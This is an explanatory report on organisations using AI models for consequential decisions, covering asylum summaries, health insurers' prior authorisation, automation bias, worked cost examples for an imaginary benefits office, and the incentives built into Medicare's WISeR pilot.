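# Relying on AI systems for consequential decisions: inconsistent judgement, cost-cutting and over-trust

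## What it means to let an AI system decide

Insurers, employers, lenders and public agencies use AI models to make, or help make, decisions about people's medical care, jobs and money. Many of the newer systems are large language models, which take in a document and a written instruction and produce text in reply. They can process a long file in seconds and cost little to run. They also make some mistakes that few people would make, and they can answer the same question differently on different days. Anyone approving such a system, or judging one already in use, needs to know what it saves, what mistakes it makes, and whether the people who check its work will notice them.

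An organisation may know about an AI system's errors before it starts using it. In 2024 the British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, ran a trial of a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, some of them more than 50 pages long. Technical specialists checked every summary before use and judged 9% of them inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimated that the tool saved 23 minutes a case, and recommended dealing with its limitations before any full rollout. The minister Alex Norris repeated the 9% figure in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, on 20 April 2026, and the tool went live a week later.

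This is fairly understandable, because the tool does save time and decision-makers must still read all the evidence. The Home Office may also have improved the tool in the eighteen months after the trial, though the minister gave no newer error rate. The evaluation did not report how often officials misread or forget something when they work without a summary, so it is unclear whether the 9% error rate is worse than working without one.

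AI systems also fail on *obvious cases*, meaning those on which informed people applying the stated rule agree almost unanimously. For example, someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away should drive there, because the car has to come too, yet several well-known models have recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility of this sort. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues selected questions that trip models up, so the result doesn't estimate how often models err in everyday use. A model that does badly on these questions may still handle most ordinary files correctly, which is why an organisation can know about the failures and still want the model.

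### The model's part in the decision

A *consequential decision* is one that materially changes a person's care, income, job, liberty or legal standing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, covering education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending court challenge delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

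A model can play one of four *decision roles* in a consequential decision. It advises when it supplies material or a suggestion and a person decides, as with the Home Office's summaries. It sorts cases for attention when its output determines which files people look at, or in what order. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. A model decides subject to review when its answer stands unless a person changes it. Health insurers can use a model this way for the initial review of a request to cover treatment. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* includes an Iowa law that permits this but forbids insurers to deny, delay or downgrade a request based solely on AI. Finally, a model decides alone when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing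 it, as when an insurer's software immediately approves a simple request.

One process can combine these roles, so the statement that "the AI does not decide" can be true and still leave out most of what matters. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reported that Cigna told Congress AI is "never used for a denial". In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals, accepts that such statements are technically correct. But she points out that the software first approves the requests that look straightforward and sends the rest to a clinician. Even if a person writes every denial, the software has already determined which patients could receive one. A request that the software wrongly approves never reaches a clinician.

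Sutter's employer is on the hospitals' side of the billing dispute, and she gives no figures for how often routing changes an outcome. Few insurers publish figures that would settle the question. But her description of the mechanism doesn't depend on them, and most state laws don't restrict that mechanism. *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that nearly all of the new state laws let insurers use AI to flag, recommend and pre-screen, and restrict its use only at the denial.

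Colorado's act also covers earlier steps in a decision. It applies where a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring" or recommending. It exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read, so a tool like the Home Office's would probably fall outside it. That exemption is a concern because a summary can leave out a fact that the caseworker needs. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, makes this point and notes that a summary is newly generated text. How much an omission matters depends on whether the caseworker goes back to the transcript.

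The number of systems counted also depends on where this line is drawn. For the 2024 inventory of AI in the US federal government, agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. For 2025, they had to flag uses where the AI was "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their flag, including the FBI triage tools. For more than half of those 32, the agency's stated reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

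Even on the narrower test, agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The government's full inventory, published in April 2026, listed 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

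A commonly cited figure is that 84% of health insurers use AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) takes it from a regulators' survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, which *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) dates to 2024. The figure counts any operational use, including disease-management programmes, so it doesn't show how many insurers let a model make decisions. A better sign of where the industry is heading is its own target of issuing at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, reported in Becker's Payer Issues' *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'*.

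### From a case file to a decision

Suppose an office wants a language model to decide whether an applicant qualifies for a payment. The office's software combines an instruction, which states the rule and the two permitted answers, "approve" and "refuse", with the applicant's file. The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. The decision is whichever of the two words the model produces at the end. Many models write out some reasoning first, which becomes part of the text used to calculate the final word.

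The software often picks the next token at random, weighted by each token's probability. If "approve" has a probability of 70% at the crucial point and "refuse" has 30%, the system will output "refuse" for the same applicant in about three runs out of ten.

This calculation also doesn't separate the rule from everything else. The rule, the applicant's story and any house style for letters are all tokens, and any of them can shift the answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six set-ups. With no instruction, the model never recommended driving, which is the right answer. When told to spell out the situation and the task before concluding, it did so 85% of the time. A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the model answered correctly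 20 times out of 20 with that instruction alone, but only 6 and 0 times when the instruction was inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in their products. These are small preprints about a single question, and the percentages won't carry over to benefit claims, but they are a good reason to retest a model after anyone edits its instructions.

The older way to automate such a decision is a scoring formula or a decision tree. A formula might give 40 points for an income below the limit and 30 for living in the district, and approve anyone with 60 or more. The same entries always give the same total, and a clerk can redo the sum by hand and see which entry led to a refusal. According to Brookings, administrators of government records can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but an AI system's reasons for suggesting a refusal may be hard to explain or even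 to reproduce.

The formula can use only the information in the form's boxes. If an applicant's income was high last month because of a one-off insurance payout, and they explained this in a letter, the formula can't take the letter into account. A language model can, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Accuracy, consistency and fairness

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right under the rule. Consistency is a separate property. A model is *inconsistent* when it gives different decisions on the same case, or on cases that differ only in ways that do not matter under the rule. The *flip rate* measures inconsistency as the share of cases whose decision changes when someone reruns the case or rewords it without changing its facts.

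Five invented applicants show how the two come apart. All five are eligible, and each of two models decides every case twice.

| Applicant | Model A, first run | Model A, second run | Model B, first run | Model B, second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Ben | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| Chloe | approve | approve | approve | approve |
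| Dev | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| Ela | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |

Both models get four out of five right on each run, so both are 80% accurate. Model A's flip rate is zero. Model B changes its decision on Ben and on Dev, which makes its flip rate 40%.

Which model is worse depends on one's point of view. Model A makes a *systematic error*, a mistake that recurs every time the model meets that kind of case. It will refuse Ela however often she applies, but a tester who finds the pattern knows what to fix. Model B's decisions about Ben and Dev depend on chance, and a tester who ran each case only once would see a single wrong refusal and not learn that Dev was also at risk. This variation is *noise*, unwanted differences among judgements that should be the same. The term also applies to people, since two officials can read the same file and disagree.

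Fairness concerns who is affected by the errors. If Ela was refused because she is paid in cash, and the rule makes no distinction based on how people are paid, then Model A is consistent but treats everyone in her position badly. A model can also be unfair because its designers set it the wrong task, even if it performs that task accurately. KFF describes algorithms that used the cost of people's health care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients often have lower costs because they have less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated how ill they were. Running the algorithms twice, or checking their cost predictions against the bills, would not have revealed this problem.

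### Automation bias

The usual safeguard is *human review*, in which a person checks a model's output before it takes effect. Its main weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it, which lets the system's errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

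Letting an AI system decide can lead to two kinds of error. A person may act on wrong advice, which psychologists call a commission error, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which they call an omission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition of each. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error by having participants prescribe drugs with or without software that gives safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. When the software failed to flag a real error, participants using it missed 28.7% more errors than those without it. They also acted on false alerts.

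The asylum trial could not have detected this, because specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries they judged faulty before decision-makers could use them. The Home Office found a similar share of sound decisions with and without the remaining summaries. None of the staff it interviewed thought that a summary had influenced them, but this is weak evidence, because a person who has overlooked a fact doesn't know it. When asked in April 2026 how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers now that the tool is live, Norris pointed to the duty to read all the evidence and to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. He did not mention a specialist check of each summary.

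### A benefits office with invented numbers

Real organisations rarely publish costs and errors side by side, so the calculations in later sections use an imaginary benefits office with invented numbers. The office decides 100,000 applications a year for a payment of $2,000, and 60,000 of the applicants are eligible. It can leave the decisions to its officials or hand them to a model. A *wrongful refusal* means refusing an eligible applicant, and a *wrongful approval* means approving an ineligible one.

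| | Officials | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per decision | $25 | $0.50 |
| Cost per year | $2,500,000 | $50,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrongful approvals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All refusals | 41,000 | 44,000 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |

The officials and the model differ in accuracy by only three points, but an eligible applicant is twice as likely to be wrongly refused by the model (10%) as by the officials (5%). Appeals would reveal only some of these errors, because the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body reverses, covers only the people who appeal.

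The office could also mix the roles, letting the model approve alone and sending its refusals to officials. They would then review 44,000 files, 38,000 of them correctly refused and 6,000 wrongly refused, while the 2,000 wrongful approvals would go out unreviewed. The effect of the review depends on the *catch rate*, the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The officials would have to catch half of the 6,000 wrongful refusals just to reduce them to the 3,000 that they make on their own.

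## Who saves money and who bears the errors

An organisation can gain financially from using a model that it knows makes more mistakes than its staff. The savings reach its budget within the year, while applicants bear most of the losses from the mistakes. The imaginary benefits office illustrates how large the difference can be.

### What the benefits office gains

Suppose the office lets the model decide all 100,000 applications and has an official glance at each decision before it goes out. The model costs $0.50 a case and the glance costs $2.50, so the year's decisions cost $300,000 instead of $2.5 million, a saving of $2.2 million. Suppose also that the glance corrects one in five of the model's 6,000 wrongful refusals and none of its wrongful approvals. That leaves 4,800 wrongful refusals, 1,800 more than the officials make when they decide the cases themselves.

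Dividing the $2.2 million by those 1,800 people gives about $1,222. The switch is worthwhile only if each extra wrongful refusal does less harm than that.

Each of the 1,800 loses a $2,000 payment, but taxpayers keep that money. An economist would usually cancel the applicant's loss against the taxpayers' gain and count only the further harm, such as late rent, an expensive loan or days spent on an appeal. The $1,222 is the limit for this further harm. Cancelling the two amounts assumes that $2,000 matters as much to taxpayers as to someone who qualifies for help, which is hard to reconcile with having the benefit at all. If a dollar is worth more than about 1.6 times as much to the applicant, the switch does more harm than good even without any further harm.

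The office's own accounts look quite different. Suppose one in ten of the 1,800 appeals and wins.

| | Effect on the office's budget |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper decisions | +$2,200,000 |
| Payments withheld from 1,800 eligible people | +$3,600,000 |
| Back payments to the 180 who appeal and win | −$360,000 |
| Total | +$5,440,000 |

More than half of the office's gain comes from its mistakes. Even if all 1,800 people appealed and won, the office would only hand back the $3.6 million it already owed and would still be $2.2 million better off. If 180 people appealed and won, each appeal would have to cost the office about $30,000 on top of the back payment to cancel the gain.

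This can happen without anyone planning it. A wrongful approval appears in the accounts as $2,000 spent, and an auditor may later find it, but a wrongful refusal appears as $2,000 unspent, just as a correct refusal does. A finance director who sees spending fall after the switch can't tell from the accounts how much of the fall comes from avoiding waste and how much is money that eligible people should have received.

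Many real agencies have a weaker incentive than this. If benefits come out of a separate fund, the manager gains only the administrative saving. The government can also end up paying for errors years later, as Australia's did after its Robodebt scheme. The incentive is stronger for private insurers and for contractors whom an agency pays out of savings, as in Medicare's WISeR programme.

### Which mistakes an insurer counts

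Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays an insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer must cover the care the member needs. Within legal limits, the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. Insurers control spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment.

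Insurers rarely show outsiders how they weigh the two kinds of error, but *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Most of the documents date from 2019 to 2022. The majority party's staff wrote the report, but they included replies from the companies.

In an October 2022 presentation, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and similar admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per approval. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 per denial. Many of the denials may have been right, but this difference gives a company far more reason to prevent doubtful approvals than to speed up clear ones.

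In 2019 CVS tested a model that could approve admission requests automatically. Its staff compared two settings, one to maximise savings and one to maximise automatic approvals. For each, they recorded a "Mistake" rate, the share of requests the model approved that CVS personnel thought the company should have denied. For Medicare Advantage members, the rate was 1.5% on the savings setting and 2.1% on the approvals setting. This difference turned a projected net saving of about $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000.

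A model that can only approve can't wrongly refuse anyone by itself, so it made sense for CVS to track wrongful approvals. But CVS judged those approvals against its staff's decisions. If the staff had been too strict with some group of patients, a model that correctly approved those patients would have looked worse. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote the Stanford study of AI in health insurance, raised a related concern with KFF Health News: AI trained on the decisions of a bad human system could replicate that system or make it worse. CVS told the Subcommittee that it did not use the model to decide admissions in those years. It introduced the model in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

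Appeals could reveal wrongful denials, but patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers at least partly reversed most of the appealed denials.

### Good averages and bad results

An average can hide large differences between groups of cases. When CVS's staff broke down the results for the savings setting, they found mistake rates of 0.5% for admissions to acute hospitals and 5.2% for post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing needed after a hospital stay).

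UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, denied 7.3% of all Medicare Advantage requests in 2019 and 7.6% in 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% over the same period. Only the overall rate was public, so an outsider would have had no reason to suspect a change.

A demonstration for a prospective buyer can be even less informative. Suppose the benefits office tries the model on 50 files chosen at random. At 92% accuracy, it should get about 46 right, which looks respectable. Suppose also that 1% of applicants are paid in cash and the model refuses all of them. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 files comes from such an applicant, in which case even an honest demonstration would not reveal the problem. Over a full year the model would refuse 1,000 of these applicants, including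 600 eligible people if they qualify at the usual rate, and this would lower its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

### What insurers told investors

Executives from nearly every major US health insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would help them save money, KFF Health News reported. UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, gave the most detail. It plans to invest $3 billion in AI in 2026 and 2027 and expects to cut operating costs by almost $1 billion in 2026, largely because of AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026). On its first-quarter earnings call, the company said it expected to earn back twice what it invests, much of it within 12 to 18 months. By June, its executives said they were already seeing this return.

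Other insurers' figures combine AI with ordinary cost-cutting. On 30 September, Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity initiative that covers AI, better management of suppliers and more efficient employees, according to *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Sun Life says that AI, digital health tools and other cost containment saved it and its employer clients more than $68 million in 2025, according to PYMNTS.

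These figures come from the companies themselves, and none of them isolates the money saved by using AI in coverage decisions. UnitedHealth is also spending a third of its $1.5 billion AI budget for 2026 on software products and platforms, according to *UnitedHealth is spending $1.5B on AI this year* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Sandeep Dadlani, who runs the company's technology division, says that almost 99% of its AI applications are administrative, though that is a broad category. Morgan Stanley analysts think the potential savings are clear, and singled out prior authorisation as one of the manual processes where AI could save the most.

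### The dispute over routing

Insurers say they do not use AI to deny care. "We only approve using AI," Dadlani told reporters in June. "We never deny using AI." UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, said something similar in July, as have Cigna and Aetna, TechTarget reported. Also in July, PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth’s AI Bet Paid Off. Now It Is Selling the Playbook* (2026) reported that every claim and prior authorisation at UnitedHealth now runs through AI. This is consistent with the insurers' statements if the software sorts every request and people make the decisions to refuse.

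Critics such as the billing executive Stacie Sutter object to this sorting because it determines which requests enter what she calls the "denial risk pathway". She also says hospitals don't know what criteria the software uses, so they can't tell which extra details would get a request approved.

Internal UnitedHealthcare documents give some support to this argument. In early 2021, one of the company's committees considered a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. The model took into account how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much staff time an automatic approval would save. In early tests, reviews went faster and clinicians denied more requests.

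According to the committee's minutes, denials increased because the original reviewers had missed evidence against the requests. If that is right, some of the extra denials corrected earlier mistakes. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was more suspicious, because the company's denials of post-acute care rose sharply soon afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the model caused that rise, but the test suggests that a tool can increase denials even when a person makes every one.

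A second dispute concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Patients have sued, claiming that UnitedHealth and other insurers relied on the algorithm to limit care. UnitedHealth says it didn't use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department found that naviHealth had denied 14% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) raises concerns about contractors' training and oversight. The comparison between companies can't separate the algorithm's effect from differences in training, patients or instructions to staff.

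Sutter wants insurers to publish denial and overturn rates separately for the requests that software sends to clinicians and for the rest. This would be useful, but the software is supposed to pick out doubtful requests, so a higher denial rate among them wouldn't prove much. A better test would be to give two groups of clinicians the same requests and tell only one group which ones the software had flagged. If the group that was told denied more of the flagged requests, the flag would be affecting decisions. Checking those extra denials against the coverage rules would show whether the effect was good or bad.

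### Targets and rivals

Managers often have to find savings faster than anyone can test a system. On 21 April 2021, a vice president at CVS told colleagues that she had been asked to find $19.5 million in savings from the Medicare business for 2022 and that they needed a list by the middle of the following week. One idea was an AI product that monitored patients in nursing facilities. Another employee wrote that the moves were needed fast "for their bid", apparently meaning the company's offer to Medicare for the coming year.

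CVS first expected the product to save $10–15 million over three years, but by November 2021 it projected $77.3 million. A fall in the use of nursing facilities may mean that fewer people stay longer than they need to, or that some go home too soon, and you can't tell which from the projected savings. CVS ended the programme in 2023. Deadlines can have the same effect in government, as when US officials used AI in 2025 to help choose which grants and contracts to cut.

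Competition adds to the pressure to adopt AI. UnitedHealth made AI central to its recovery plan after its profits collapsed in 2025, and investors expect the technology to raise its earnings. A rival that waited for better evidence would have to explain its higher costs to the same investors.

Hospitals are also using AI to increase what they collect. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which write up a patient's visit and help the hospital record more of the codes that determine its payment. *Hospital AI use is causing medical bills to soar* (Hale, 2026) reported that Blue Cross, a group of health insurers, estimates the extra insurance costs from hospitals' use of AI at $1 billion. Blue Cross has an interest in blaming hospitals. Some of the extra billing may be for care that hospitals used to provide without charging, and some may be inflated.

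If both sides keep buying AI, much of what each saves may become a cost to the other. Health Care Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, by opponents of insurers' current practices, describes patents from UnitedHealth subsidiaries for software that could write authorisation requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. They acknowledge that a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the technology.

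It is not clear that most companies outside health insurance make money from AI. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, most respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. But fewer than four in ten reported that AI had any effect on operating profit. Profits may lag behind spending, and a survey can miss savings that a firm has already used to cut its prices. Even so, an organisation can't assume that a model will pay for itself, and using one may expose applicants to more errors without saving any money.

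### Cutting staff first

Employing fewer people is the quickest way to save money with a model, and organisations sometimes cut staff before they know how well the model works. In January 2019 CVS projected that prior authorisation requests in the division covering its Medicare Advantage members would grow by 16% that year, while the clinical team reviewing them would shrink from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would therefore have about 28% more requests. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations attributes the plan to automation that CVS was developing. One of the main projects, which would approve requests automatically, did not start until August 2020, and then covered only some procedures.

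UnitedHealth says it has seen no direct link between AI and job cuts. Its operating savings could come from lower turnover, fewer outside contractors or less overtime, but its public figures don't show whether they do.

Some employers have started hiring people again after replacing staff with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant.

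Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls to staff. The union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs.

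Both cases involve customer service, where bad results soon affect the employer. An unhappy customer calls again or takes their money elsewhere, and a union can count the calls. But when an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person often gives up, which reduces the agency's workload. So if few organisations reverse their use of AI in consequential decisions, it may be because they are less likely to hear about its failures, rather than because AI works better there.

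### The moral crumple zone

An organisation that cuts its reviewing staff still needs someone to answer for mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that public accounts of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447 put too much of the blame on the human operators.

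A nominal reviewer can play the same role in an office. In April 2021 UnitedHealthcare staff presented a tool that points clinicians to the most relevant evidence in a patient's file. When committee members asked whether the tool might create a risk of bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking that the evidence was acceptable. They also learned that the tool had shortened each review by six to ten minutes in tests.

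Keeping a clinician responsible is reasonable, and a tool that finds the right page quickly can free up time for judgement. But if the organisation uses all the saved time to cut costs, the clinician is just as responsible but has less chance to notice what the tool left out.

The benefits office is a more extreme example, because it now pays for $2.50 of an official's time on a case that used to get $25. If a full decision takes 30 minutes, the review takes three. An official who checks 10,000 files will correct 120 of about 600 wrongful refusals and sign off the other 480. When a newspaper reports one of those 480, the office can truthfully say that an official reviewed the case. The official's name is on the letter, but the manager who set the three-minute limit isn't named in the file.

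This gives an organisation a reason to keep a human reviewer, even one who corrects very little. "A person reviews every decision" is therefore almost worthless as evidence unless the organisation says how long the reviewer had, what they could see, and how often they disagreed with the model.

### The case for adoption

The strongest reason to automate these decisions is to shorten the wait for the many people whose requests will be approved anyway. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in full in 2024, according to KFF. Software that approves the clear cases immediately would spare millions of patients a delay, and some delays make people sicker.

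UnitedHealth's figures suggest that faster decisions are possible. The company says it approves 90% of authorisation requests within a business day on average. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it also reports that its PreCheck tool for prescriptions has cut approval times from more than eight hours to under 30 seconds, denials for missing information by 68% and appeals by 88%. UnitedHealth has an interest in publishing its best results, and a prescription is usually a simpler case than a stay in a nursing facility. Still, the automation seems to have reduced denials for missing information, which don't help patients who qualify for the drug.

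Hospitals can benefit too. Sutter's company, which criticises insurers' use of AI, works with a national insurer to handle authorisation requests with no human work on either side. She says answers come back within an hour, with a success rate of 92%. The arrangement covers only radiology so far, but both sides seem to want it.

Another real-time system at UnitedHealth lets doctors and hospitals check whether a patient's insurance covers a service, and it has handled about a billion transactions since 2025, The Spokesman-Review reported. This could improve access to care, since a patient who learns before treatment that a service isn't covered can look for an alternative or challenge the decision. Public agencies have backlogs too, and saving 23 minutes on every case could matter to someone who has waited months for an asylum decision.

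Some of the spending that reviewers prevent is waste. Medicare tested prior authorisation for regular, non-emergency ambulance journeys and found that it saved about $650 million over four years. It extended the requirement nationwide after the test met conditions that included maintaining access to care and its quality. The test began in 2014 and isn't evidence about today's AI, but it shows that refusals can save public money without leaving patients worse off. Mello, who warns that AI may copy wrongful denials, also told KFF Health News that her team found "real positives alongside the risks".

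A benefits office that wanted these gains could spend part of its savings on review. It could let the model approve the 56,000 applications it classifies as eligible and pay officials the full $25 to decide each of the 44,000 it would refuse. This would cost $1.15 million a year, still $1.35 million less than using officials for everything. If the officials caught half of the model's wrongful refusals, eligible applicants would be no more likely to be wrongly refused than if officials decided every case, and most would get an answer immediately. But a manager whose only target is the budget would choose a glance at every case instead, because the office would spend $850,000 less on decisions and pay out $3.6 million less in benefits.

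## Medicare's WISeR programme and payment from savings

The imaginary benefits office gains from wrongful refusals because it keeps the money it should have paid. In a US government pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model), private companies review requests for treatment and receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request is refused. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has published the payment formula, so anyone can work out when a refusal earns a company money.

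### What the pilot covers

WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly rather than through a Medicare Advantage insurer. Doctors in traditional Medicare usually treat the patient first and send in a claim afterwards. Regional contractors process the claims and check a small percentage before paying. Before 2026, only a short list of services needed prior authorisation.

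CMS expanded that list in six states on 1 January 2026 and assigned a technology company to each one. According to Financial Express, the companies are Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix Health (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona). The listed services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal. The pilot excludes emergency care and runs until the end of 2031.

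To justify the model, CMS cited an estimate that waste makes up 25% of US health spending in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), though the figure for care with little or no benefit in traditional Medicare was much smaller, at $1.9–5.8 billion in 2022. It also had evidence that prior authorisation works. Medicare's spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, which CMS attributes partly to prior authorisation. In the earlier ambulance test, emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not rise.

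Skin substitutes were the most striking example of possible waste. Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures reported by Financial Express. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationwide on WISeR's services in 2024.

Patients' needs are unlikely to have changed that much in five years. But Medicare has also changed how it pays for skin substitutes, which should cut spending on them by 90%, or nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. If that forecast is right, the payment change will produce most of the savings without anyone reviewing a request, and the case for WISeR will depend largely on the other services, which cost about $2 billion in 2024.

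### One request from start to finish

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a spinal injection. The doctor can send a request and the medical records to Innovaccer, either directly or through the regional contractor. The doctor can also skip this step, give the injection and send in a claim. The regional contractor then holds the claim while Innovaccer reviews it, and the doctor has 45 days to supply the records.

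Innovaccer checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Its software may approve a request without human review, but a clinician must review every refusal. Innovaccer should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

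An appeal is harder. The doctor must warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, give the injection anyway, and submit a claim for the regional contractor to deny. The doctor or patient can appeal only after that denial, so a patient who goes without the injection cannot appeal.

### When a refusal pays

CMS pays its regional contractors for what their reviews cost, so they earn the same whether they approve a claim or deny it. It pays the WISeR companies nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives this formula:

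payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in that state when a patient receives the service, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the company can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for 60–84%, and 90% for anything lower.

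In March, the campaign group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) put the companies' share at "as much as 20 percent". CMS had amended the payment terms in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

For a hypothetical service with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 4%, a company with a top quality score would receive $240 ($1,000 × 0.96 × 0.25) for a refusal that stands.

| What happens to the request | Company's payment |
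| --- | --- |
| The company approves it | $0 |
| The company refuses it and the doctor gives up | $240 |
| The company refuses it, then approves a resubmission made within 120 days | $0 |
| The company refuses it, the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | $0 (CMS takes back any payment already made) |
| The company refuses it, and a new request succeeds more than 120 days later | $240 |

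The last row follows from the guide's definition of a resubmission. CMS treats a request made after 120 days as new, so approving it doesn't cancel the payment for the first refusal.

Suppose the company wrongly refuses 100 requests that meet Medicare's rules. Each refusal costs it $40 in clinician time, and each resubmission costs another $60 and always succeeds. If 60 of the 100 doctors resubmit, the company receives $9,600 for the other 40 patients and spends $7,600 on reviews, so it makes $2,000 from these refusals. It would lose money only if more than about two-thirds of the doctors resubmitted.

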